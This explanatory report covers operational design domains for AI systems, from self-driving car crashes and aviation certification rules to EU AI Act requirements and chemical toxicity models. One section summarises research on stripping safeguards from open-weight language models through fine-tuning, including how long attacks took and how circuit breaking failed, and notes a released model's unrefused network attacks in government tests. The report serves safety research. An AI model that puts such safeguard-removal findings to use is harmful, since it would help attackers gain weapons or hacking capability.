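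The system failed within its domain. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software labelled her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. After the delay, the software calculated that braking could no longer prevent a collision and began only a gradual slowdown.

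The changing labels were a warning sign, and some monitors check for such inconsistency. By 2.7 seconds before impact, the labels had changed several times and the car was about 52 metres away. Within Uber's braking limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, or about 62 with the one-second delay. But a monitor that braked whenever a label changed would also produce many of the false alarms that Uber wanted to avoid.

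Uber relied on the operator as the fallback, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB judged her failure to monitor the road to be the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture to be a contributing factor. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

### When the monitor shares the system's weakness

Since October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has been investigating whether the software that monitors the cameras in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) fails to detect poor visibility. FSD is another system that a driver must supervise, and it relies on cameras alone. Tesla added the monitoring software when it began phasing out radar in 2021, to detect when the cameras' performance had degraded.

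NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its vision, such as glare or dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026 and estimates that the new stage covers 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

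In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla which low-visibility conditions its system cannot recognise. For conditions the system can recognise, the request asked how long it takes to recognise them, alert the driver and disengage. NHTSA has not yet decided whether there is a defect.

If the concerns about Tesla's system are correct, it fails to detect when it reaches the edge of its domain. Tesla built a monitor for poor visibility, but the monitor depended on the cameras it was checking. Glare that hides the car ahead may therefore also prevent the monitor from detecting that visibility is poor. A separate sensor could help if the same glare or dust did not affect it too.

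### Connecting uncertainty to risk

Even a reliable warning has limited use if it does not indicate how dangerous the situation is. For their self-parking car, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance link the network's uncertainty to the current conditions and to the ways an accident could happen.

The researchers start with a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace its causes in a fault tree. For the collision to happen, a pedestrian must be present, and either the detector must miss them or the car must fail to brake in time. Each cause depends on measurable conditions, such as fog for detection and a wet surface for braking. The researchers convert the tree into a Bayesian network, which combines the probabilities. They add estimates of how complete the training data are, how adequate the tests were, and how uncertain the detector is. They measure the detector's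 uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off and checking how much its outputs vary.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a pedestrian is present 2% of the time. On a clear, dry day, the detector misses 1% of pedestrians and the brakes act too late in 1% of cases. The probability of a collision is

0.02 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0004

If fog raises the share of missed pedestrians to 10% and a wet surface raises the share of late braking to 5%, it becomes

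0.02 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.0029

which is about seven times as high. The car could slow down in response, well before it reached a fixed limit for fog. An affinity score alone could not support that decision, because it has no connection to pedestrians or brakes.

The result depends on the probabilities, which experts initially supply and engineers can update from simulations. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the method in the driving simulator CARLA and used it to calculate confidence as the weather changed. They did not test whether this confidence predicts errors better than the detector's own uncertainty does.

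They also used an algorithm to refine the domain's limits from simulated drives, but its printed rules conflict. Under the same lighting, sun and fog conditions, one rule excludes all speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if rainfall is below a limit. A reviewer can spot the contradiction because the rules are readable, but a monitor running both would need a way to choose between them.

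## General-purpose models, trained before their uses are fixed

A company that computes an operating domain from old flight records knows that it is building something for aircraft, but the developer of a large language model may not know what the model will be used for. The developer trains the model to predict text from hundreds of millions of documents on almost every subject people write about, and customers later use the same model as a tutor, a programmer or a medical adviser. This is the most extreme form of the data-first order, because the developer collects the data before anyone has fixed the model's purpose or its domain.

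Computing an operating domain from a general-purpose model's training documents would help little, because a region fitted to most of the web excludes hardly anything and includes whatever the web contains about making weapons. Developers instead set limits after the initial training by publishing a usage policy, training the model further to refuse some requests, and filtering its inputs and outputs. The deployer, the company that builds a product on the model, then adds its own instructions and restrictions.

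*Science of Safe AI* describes safety as less well defined and more dependent on context for chatbots than for robots. An answer about the maximum dose of a painkiller may help a nurse but endanger a suicidal teenager. The workshop report also advises designers to expect users who make mistakes, game the system or use it for something nobody intended, so users will soon break a limit that exists only in a policy document. It recommends building safety into the learning itself, which raises the question of whether safety introduced that early lasts longer than safety added afterwards.

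### Leaving dangerous material out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this for knowledge related to biological weapons. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers set during training). Anyone can download and run such a model or change it, including by fine-tuning it (training it further on new text). Attackers have consistently undone earlier safeguards with at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

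The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion contained more instructions and specialist material. One model read everything. The others read filtered versions, with some documents repeated to make up the same amount. The full filter had two stages:

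1. Keywords. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, passed without further checks.
2. Classifier. A smaller network, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, scored the rest. It was there to separate worrying material from ordinary biology that happens to mention pathogens. Documents above a set score were out.

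Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keywords had caught, which was 8.42% of the general text and 9.36% of the later material. A milder version applied the classifier to the later material only and removed 4.96% of it. Both versions removed much harmless text, because the researchers preferred that to missing harmful text.

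They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless but cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, against 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped the items that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also added a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

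### Early and late safeguards under attack

The late safeguard in the comparison was circuit breaking. It trains small additions to a finished model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual internal signals, while harmless text still produces its own. O'Brien and colleagues tried it alone and with a second technique that trains the model to withstand deliberate disturbances of those signals.

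| Test | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | Better than no safeguard | Slightly better than filtering |
| Rating each answer separately | At chance | Slightly worse than filtering |
| Prompt with 16 worked examples | Better than no safeguard | Better than filtering |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Unaffected | Soon fails |
| Fine-tuning on threat-related text | Largely holds for 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
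| Answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| Fine-tuning, then answer supplied | Fails | Fails |

Filtering the training data and adding safeguards later work about equally well until somebody changes the model's weights. After that, the protection from filtering lasts more than ten times as long. Further training on unrelated text can also disable circuit breaking, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents could remove that safeguard without meaning to.

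A likely explanation comes from earlier work by Jain and co-authors, which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay in the model. A little more fine-tuning removes the wrapper. If a model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it.

Teaching it is not especially hard, though. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run 10,000 or more. O'Brien and colleagues expect the shortage of good training text to be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons text. It is unknown how much of the real text an attacker would need.

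A model can still work in a region left out of its training data. Filtering, for example, failed completely when the prompt contained the answer. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Similarly, the runway network in the monitoring study worked almost as well outside the landing cone as inside it.

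This weakness matters for AI agents that can search the web, though less than it first seems, because a person could run the same search without the model. Adding circuit breaking to filtering blocked answers drawn from supplied text and gave the best overall protection, but no combination protected the model when it was fine-tuned and then given a passage.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the threat-related papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed the results into the last part of training. This failed, and models often scored higher afterwards, perhaps because even wrong biology helped them guess the answers to biology questions.

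### Facts and habits

Other work on safer pretraining is less encouraging. Maini and co-authors, and separately a team led by Li, removed toxic and generally harmful text before training models with fewer than 2 billion weights. After further safety training, these models were sometimes easier to trick with hostile prompts than unfiltered models given the same safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of Maini's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to corrupt by fine-tuning.

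Both teams suspected that a model needs some exposure to harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues apply this explanation only to tendencies, such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, which need no precise knowledge. A technical fact is different because it appears in a small share of documents, and a model that has not read them cannot easily reconstruct it. Results from Lee and co-authors fit this account. They trained models of up to 500 million weights to imitate other models on filtered data, and the unwanted abilities stayed suppressed through attacks of up to 500 steps.

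The distinction is still a hypothesis. The evidence for it comes from small models and, in the largest experiment, from one branch of biology. The distinction also leaves out skills such as hacking, which depend on both knowledge of particular software and programming ability.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI tried removing hacking material from the training of a model near the frontier. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. During that extra training, the model became steadily better at breaking into software, although nobody had set out to teach it to do so. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced the improvement to security-related text in the middle stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. Moonshot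 removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

It then ran a test on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

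| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking material kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The extra training would have added 57.2 percentage points, but removing the material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

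The effect may have been so small for two reasons. First, Moonshot began removing data only after K3 had finished its first and longest stage of training, so K3.1 Pro had already been trained on whatever that stage contained. This makes the case a poor test of the method in *Deep Ignorance*, which filters data from the start of training. Second, finding out why a program crashes takes much of the same skill as making it crash on purpose, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model's programming ability.

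The scores are evidence that coding and security skills overlap. K3 went through the same first stage of training but solved only a third of the tasks. The other 47.7 points came from later training that left out the material Moonshot had identified as security-related. Some of that material may have slipped through, but general coding practice probably accounts for most of the rise. If so, filtering from the start would lower the score further, but not close to zero unless the developer also gave up much of the model's ability to program.

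According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing weights that would push hacking ability past what the best existing models can do, which is a more modest aim than making a model harmless. The company also said that open models help defenders, for example by letting organisations check old software that rarely gets attention. But a limit defined by what other companies have released moves whenever they release something stronger. An ODD would have the same fault if it allowed a car to drive in any fog that some other car could handle.

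The British government's AI Security Institute has since tested the released weights. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the model with one that Anthropic released in June under restricted access. The two did about equally well at attacking three simulated computer networks, and neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model, so the result is consistent with Moonshot's stated aim, but it also shows that the aim does not rule out releasing a model that can attack networks. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to modify or trick it. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

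The developer of a hosted model can watch for attacks and cut off the attacker. Moonshot gave up that option when it published its model's weights in November. In the terms used for cars and aircraft, the model has only the monitors and fallbacks that each user chooses to install.

### Writing an ODD for a general-purpose model

Filtering changes what a model can do, whereas an operating domain would define where people may use it. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes operational design domains (ODDs) for all kinds of AI systems, including general-purpose models. The paper dates from March 2023, when GPT-3 was a leading example of such models, and appeared again as a preprint in June 2026.

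Khlaaf objects that most AI audits measure general properties, such as bias or accuracy, without fixing an "operational envelope". A general-purpose model has so many possible uses, each with its own risks, that no audit can assess them all at once. Aviation authorities, by contrast, certify a particular design against particular requirements. On Moonshot's hacking test, for example, a score of 81% implies different risks if a bank uses the model to check its own code than if a criminal gang uses it.

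The proposed ODD has five categories. Khlaaf fills them in for several hazards, including one posed by a skin-cancer classifier whose training data included too few patients with darker skin.

| Category | What it records | Entry for the skin-cancer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, from a list of 17 such as law or finance | Human health |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including people whose data the system uses and anyone supervising it | End user |
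| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise, such as data, source code or an interface | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that the harm could fall on disproportionately | Race |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose or expose | Data |

Assessors go through the combinations of categories for one intended use and list the hazards they find. They rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, decide how to reduce it, and rate it again. For the classifier, the hazard is the gap in the training data, which could lead to a missed cancer. Auditors who reported only average accuracy could easily overlook both.

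This kind of ODD is looser than those for aircraft and cars. It has no ranges, and software could not check during operation whether the system is still inside "human health". It works better as a checklist for hazard analysis, much like the step engineers take before writing an ODD. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods to future research, although the ratings depend on them. Khlaaf makes a good argument from engineering practice that audits without an envelope miss risks, but does not compare audits done with and without one.

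### Bounding one deployment

One objection is that language has no short list of parameters. Even with only five inputs, VCAS had a domain of 55 million boxes before simplification. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. Nearly all are nonsense, but nobody has a set of dimensions for sorting the rest into safe and unsafe, and the same sentence can be either, depending on who types it and why. O'Brien and colleagues note that attempts to define acceptable behaviour usually leave grey areas that people can exploit. They avoided the problem by using an existing test as their target.

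Khlaaf proposes assessing each intended use separately. For example, if an airline uses a language model to rebook passengers, its engineers can list everything the assistant is able to do, even though they cannot list every message a passenger might send. The assistant might be able to read one customer's booking, offer seats on the airline's own flights, and refund up to $200. Ordinary software can enforce those limits whatever the model writes. If a passenger gets the model to promise $5,000, the refund system will still pay no more than $200, though the airline may face a dispute over the promise.

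The reply works well for actions but less well for words. If the same passenger asks whether it is safe to fly three weeks after surgery, the answer itself can do harm, so the airline has to keep the conversation on bookings. That takes a classifier, which makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are off-topic, and the classifier catches 95% of these while wrongly rejecting 2% of the others. Five off-topic messages get through, and 198 of the 293 rejected messages, about two-thirds, are acceptable. The problem is harder still for a medical or legal assistant, because the dangerous questions are on topic.

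Filtering could make such limits easier to enforce. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a hosted model could train it without dual-use biology, then connect it to a database on the subject only for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory would get the database, but the airline would not. Filtering failed in their experiments mainly because the model could still use text supplied to it, but this arrangement would make that ability useful. The idea fails for open-weight models, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can connect any database.

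## What aviation, road and product rules require of a domain

Manufacturers need an authority's approval before they can sell an airliner or, in most countries, a self-driving car, so a domain computed from existing data is useful to them only if authorities accept it. The rules for aircraft, road vehicles and AI products all call for a statement of where a system should work, and none of them forbids outright computing part of that statement from existing data. EASA's guidance comes closest to prescribing the order in which the domain is defined and the data are collected, but aviation has no binding rule on the subject yet.

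### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA's 2024 concept paper has the most detailed wording on domains. EASA describes it as a first set of objectives and gives developers who follow it no "warranty of fitness to obtain a final EASA approval". Until formal rules exist, EASA can apply the objectives to a single project through a Certification Review Item, a document that settles how the agency will handle an unusual issue.

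The paper also limits how critical an AI component may be. Aviation engineers grade software by the harm its failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). At first, EASA will not accept components that include anything at level A or B, and it will accept unsupervised learning only at level D. It set these limits because operators have little experience with machine learning and nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

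This limit affects collision avoidance, the example that researchers have used most to study domains. A wrong advisory could cause two airliners to collide, so a network that gives these advisories would probably be at level A or B. Engineers can often lower a component's level by adding an independent component that guards against its failures, but EASA rules this out for items inside an AI component. If VCAS and its safety net were parts of the same AI component, the safety net would not lower the network's level.

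In November 2025, EASA began formal rulemaking with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* explains that the specifications form a generic framework, which a second notice is to build into the regulations for each area of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the second notice would come in 2026. EASA's (2026) list of its recent work for a September conference of aviation authorities included only the first notice. The terms of reference for this rulemaking, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base it on the 2024 concept paper, so that paper's wording on domains may well appear in the rules.

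EASA expects industry standards to guide how developers choose an ODD's parameters. Industry is writing one such standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee for it in 2019. One of the committee's chairs is Fateh Kaakai, who also led the work on the take-off domain. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

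| Text | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024; guidance only | AI that assists people or works in a team with them; supervised and some unsupervised learning |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed 10 November 2025; three-month consultation over | The same kinds of AI |
| Second notice | Planned for 2026; absent from EASA's September list | Applying the framework to each area of aviation |
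| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, and AI that acts with little or no human involvement |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Supervised learning that ends before deployment; aircraft software up to level C |

The draft standard and the concept paper both set level C as the upper limit for aircraft. For air traffic control, the draft extends to software assurance level 2, the second highest, but EASA at first excludes that level. A supplier of ground equipment could therefore follow the standard and still not get its product accepted.

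### Whether EASA requires the domain first

Under the concept paper's objectives, developers define the OD (CO-04) and the ODD (DA-03), then identify data sources and "collect data in accordance with the defined ODD" (DM-01). Read literally, DM-01 implies that the ODD exists before anyone collects data.

Other passages are less strict. EASA accepts data from outside sources, such as open datasets or a weather service's records. The people who recorded this data had never seen the developer's ODD, so "collect" must also include selecting suitable records from existing data. If developers cannot trace the data back to the sensor, they may start their own record at a later stage, as long as they explain how others managed the data before then.

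EASA lets requirements emerge during development, subject to validation and a safety assessment, which is more promising for a domain defined late. It calls these derived requirements and expects some to come from defining the ODD. For example, if flight records show that crews never descend steeply in the last few miles before landing, a developer could write that limit down as a derived requirement. Safety engineers would then have to ask whether the system will ever need to handle a steep descent there. They could not determine that from the records.

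EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives, as Werner and colleagues point out, so developers may be able to compute an ODD from records. This approach seems defensible for a component's ODD, but it is hard to extend to the OD of the whole system, which has to come from the intended use.

The combination could work in practice. Suppose an airline's records cover airports up to 5,000 feet above sea level, and it wants a landing aid for all its destinations, including El Alto in Bolivia, at more than 13,000 feet. An ODD computed from those records would stop somewhere above 5,000 feet. An OD written from the route map would include El Alto, so comparing the two would expose the gap. The developer could then collect data at high airports or exclude them. If the airline had computed the OD from the same records, it would not have found the gap.

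Objective DA-07 would also require experts to review the result. They can check a table of limits, but they cannot read through the 622,110 kernels of the VCAS domain. Developers would need to give them something simpler, such as plots, lists of excluded combinations, or rules that approximate the boundary.

For the September conference, EASA suggested questions that authorities could ask applicants, including "What are the boundaries of its intended operational domain?" and what people should not use the system for. It recommended asking about operational limits and data sources before discussing detailed approval routes. A company can answer these questions at the first meeting even if it already has twenty years of recordings, but not if it must first run its algorithm for months to get the answers.

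### What the kernel-based method can contribute

In *Defining Operational Conditions*, Christensen and colleagues match their method to eleven selected objectives from the concept paper. They say the list shows potential contributions to an assurance case, "not compliance with an objective". Four of the entries show how much the method can contribute.

| Objective | What developers should do | What the method supplies | What is missing |
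|---|---|---|---|
| DA-03 | Define the ODD's parameters and trace them to the OD | An explicit test of whether a condition is inside, including relations between parameters | The link to the OD, which depends on how well others documented the records |
| DA-04 | Set quality requirements for the data | A score that exposes thinly recorded regions | Other aspects of quality, such as accurate labels |
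| DA-07 | Validate the requirements | A measure of how far the computed domain differs from one specified independently | The independent domain, and the experts' review |
| SA-03 | Set metrics, targets, thresholds and evaluation periods for monitoring in service | A score and a threshold for leaving the domain | Safety targets, evaluation periods, and any link between a low score and danger |

The item missing for DA-07 is the most serious omission, because the legacy systems the researchers recommend their method for usually have no independent domain.

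Their formal definition of similar ODDs doesn't help much with this objective either, and a reviewer would learn more from precision and recall. The definition compares the sets of outputs that two domains produce, without matching the domains condition by condition. A VCAS domain that reaches 1,000 feet above and below the aircraft could count as similar to one that reaches 8,000 feet, as long as both produce all nine advisories. Christensen and colleagues note that the definition doesn't account for how often each output occurs or how much it matters for safety, and they leave refinements to later work.

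Some of the eleven matches are loose. Objective LM-11 calls for an analysis of the stability of the algorithm that trains the network. The researchers answer that their procedure involves no random training and gives the same domain whatever the order of the records. That property of the domain is useful, but it isn't evidence about the network. The list also omits CO-04 and DM-01, the objectives that bear most directly on whether a domain may be defined after the data are collected.

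Christensen and colleagues consider it an advantage that engineers can update a data-derived domain when new records arrive, but the 2024 concept paper covers only models that stay frozen after approval. Even if the network stays the same, new records in one region can move the domain's boundary in another, because each kernel's width depends on the typical gap between records across the whole dataset.

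The earlier example, with records at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, shows the effect. Adding records at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 halves the typical gap from 1 to 0.5. The variance of the kernel at 6 becomes

0.25 × ln 8 × e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0013

compared with 0.080 before. The affinity at 5.8 falls from 0.78 to almost zero, and the condition drops out of a domain with a threshold of 0.5, although nobody learned anything new about it. Recalibrating the threshold might bring it back. Either way, an authority would have good reason to treat each update as a change to the whole domain and to ask for a fresh review.

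The calculation that runs in the aircraft also has to match the approved version. In a test with 600,000 anchors and five parameters, using only the 512 nearest kernels for each query roughly halved the computing time but changed 3.2% of the decisions about whether a condition was inside the domain. The exact calculation took about 0.3 milliseconds per query on the test hardware, so a system that issues one advisory per second might not need the shortcut.

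Christensen and colleagues conclude that engineers should treat the computed domain as one piece of evidence in a broader safety case, and the eleven entries support that conclusion.

### Standards and regulations for road vehicles

Christensen and colleagues' method does not address whether a system is safe inside its domain. For the rest of that safety case, they point to two road-vehicle standards that do, ISO 21448 and UL 4600.

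ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as when a camera that works as designed is blinded by low sun. Developers specify the function and the conditions for its use, look for conditions that could trigger a hazard, and improve the function or restrict its use. They repeat this until the remaining risk is acceptable. It is therefore normal under this standard for the domain to change after testing, although the process begins with a specification.

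The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The aim is to shrink the two hazardous groups, and the unknown hazards are harder to reduce. A data-derived domain could help because it leaves out parameter combinations that nobody recorded. This removes many unknown scenarios from use, provided the car can detect the boundary and respond safely. It does not exclude a scenario that looks ordinary in every recorded parameter, like the parked police car with its lights flashing. Developers also still have to find out whether a recorded scenario is hazardous before it counts as known under the standard.

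UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is probably the easiest to satisfy when the domain is defined late. It centres on the safety case and does not prescribe an order of development. An assessor examines whether the developer has defined the ODD adequately, whether the argument covers all of it, and what happens when the vehicle leaves it or the world changes. The developer may write the ODD before or after collecting data, but must defend it as complete either way. The standard also contains long lists of conditions and hazards to consider, which a team with old recordings can use as an independent check on them.

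Under ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, developers derive safety requirements for an AI component from those for the vehicle, then derive requirements for the datasets. A team that already has its data would need to write these requirements without tailoring them to the data, then check what the data lack. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement among its members.

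Manufacturers can usually choose which standards to follow, but they must comply with UN vehicle regulations in countries that apply them. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed on a motorway without the driver's supervision. To get approval, the manufacturer has to describe the system's ODD, including road type, speed range and weather, and show how the car detects that it is about to leave it. The regulation covers the ODD at the time of approval, not how the manufacturer arrived at it.

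The regulation does, however, set outer limits that no dataset can change. The system may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The maximum speed was originally 60 km/h and is now 130 km/h. A manufacturer's recordings of German motorway traffic would contain plenty of driving at 160 km/h, and a domain computed from them would include that speed until an engineer removed it. Recordings can justify a narrower domain than the regulation allows, for example if they include hardly any driving in tunnels.

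UN negotiators have since prepared a broader regulation for automated driving systems of all kinds. It relies more on the manufacturer's safety case and on audits of how the company manages safety, so the reasoning behind an ODD would be examined more closely than under a fixed list of tests.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The AI Act does not use the term "operational design domain" (ODD). Its nearest equivalent is the "intended purpose", the use the provider intends for a system, including the specific context and conditions. The provider states it in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation. An intended purpose is broader than a set of parameter ranges, but a provider could include an ODD in it.

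Articles 9 and 10 base their requirements on the system's intended purpose. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended, and to evaluate those that may arise from foreseeable misuse. Providers must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which people will use the system.

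Neither article requires the provider to state the purpose before collecting data. Article 10 allows for reuse, since providers must document where the data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. Providers must also assess whether the available data are suitable and identify gaps. A provider can therefore start from old data, but must judge the data against a purpose not derived from them.

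Software that controls pressure in a gas network is high-risk under the Act when it is a safety component. A supplier of such software might have ten years of operating logs, all from mild winters, although the software is meant to keep gas flowing safely all year, even in a severe frost. Under Article 10, the supplier has to identify and address this gap in the data. If the supplier instead redefined the purpose as operation in mild winters, the data would fit. But customers would then need another way to control the network in a frost, and the supplier would have to consider what happens if they leave the software running.

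The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the EU postponed them with an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the areas that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

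Articles 9 and 10 of the AI Act do not apply directly to aircraft and cars, which have their own approval rules. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes those rules, and EASA's NPA 2025-07 is part of that work. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which led to the Digital Omnibus, therefore included amendments to both the EU's basic aviation regulation and the AI Act.

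The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when its requirements take effect, until their design changes significantly. The exemption spares these systems the new paperwork but is not evidence that they are safe.

### Approval based on past service

Long before machine learning, engineers had ways to assure a component after it was developed. If a component has worked for years without trouble, its record can replace some of the evidence normally produced during development. In aviation, the software standard DO-178C calls this product service history. The equivalent in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, is the proven-in-use argument.

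Under DO-178C, applicants who argue from service history have to show that they controlled which version of the software was in service, that users reported problems reliably, that the software was stable, and that the service was long enough and took place in a relevant environment. They also have to analyse the errors that occurred and the effect of any modification. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, allows the argument only if the component has a clearly restricted and specified function and its earlier conditions of use were the same as the new ones or sufficiently close.

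ISO 26262 puts numbers on the length of service. It grades the risk that a component has to control from A, the lowest, to D. To rule out an incident rate of λ per hour with 70% confidence, a manufacturer needs about

1.2 / λ

hours of operation without an incident that could have violated a safety goal.

| Grade | Incident rate to rule out | Hours needed without an incident |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 million hours | 12 million |
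| B and C | 1 in 100 million hours | 120 million |
| D | 1 in a billion hours | 1.2 billion |

A million cars that each run for 400 hours a year would reach the total for grade D in three years. Few aircraft components could reach it, and a company with one test fleet could not.

A data-derived domain could help applicants meet the condition about the environment, which they often find hard to document. Suppose an airline wants to move an unchanged component from one type of aircraft to another. Engineers could compute a domain from the old fleet's records, score the new fleet's expected conditions against it, and list those with a low affinity. The service history offers little support for these conditions, so the component would need new tests.

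The kernel-based method merges repeated records before it draws the boundary, but it keeps a count of them. With one record per second, 3,600 records in a region represent an hour of service there. These counts can show that a large total includes little service in some conditions. If only 0.1% of the 1.2 billion hours took place in snow, there are 1.2 million hours of service in snow, enough to rule out a rate of one incident per million hours. That limit is a thousand times weaker than the overall one. The affinity alone would not reveal this, because a single record is enough to put a condition inside the domain.

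The domain cannot support the rest of the argument because it contains no incident reports, software versions or records of how the component responded. If the airline never recorded its problems properly, computing a precise boundary around its flights will not recover them.

A bigger obstacle arises when a company uses the old records to train a replacement, because service history counts only for the component that was in service. A neural network trained on twenty years of a conventional autopilot's recordings starts with no service history of its own. Retraining the network later would be a modification, and the company would have to show how much of any service history the network had gained by then still applied.

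Engineers can start building a record by running the new network alongside the old system without giving the network control of anything. On each flight in real use, they can compare the network's advice with what the old system did and what happened next. They cannot learn from this what would have happened if the pilot had taken the network's advice. But they would have a record of the network's own response to each condition, with a known software version attached, which old recordings lack.

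## Toxicity models, whose domains are drawn from their training data

Chemical regulators already work with domains computed from existing data. A company that wants to sell a chemical in the EU has to report its hazards, and instead of testing for each one, it can sometimes submit a prediction from a statistical model. Such a model, called a quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR), predicts a property of a chemical, such as whether it damages genes, from its structure.

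Developers build a toxicity model from chemicals that laboratories have already tested. They describe each chemical with numbers called descriptors, such as its molecular weight and how readily it dissolves in fat, and fit a model that links the descriptors to the test results. Whether the model is a simple equation or a neural network, its predictions are less trustworthy for chemicals unlike those in the training data, so the developers also use the training chemicals to compute a domain of applicability. This domain is the counterpart of a data-derived ODD, with descriptors in place of altitude or rainfall.

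### Rules for models and for single predictions

In November 2004, the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, agreed five principles for QSAR models that companies use to satisfy regulators. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) builds on them. (The bracketed Q is there because some of the models are qualitative.) A model should have:

1. a defined endpoint, meaning a precise statement of the property it predicts
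2. an unambiguous algorithm, so that others can reproduce its predictions
3. a defined domain of applicability
4. measures of how well it fits its training data and predicts new chemicals
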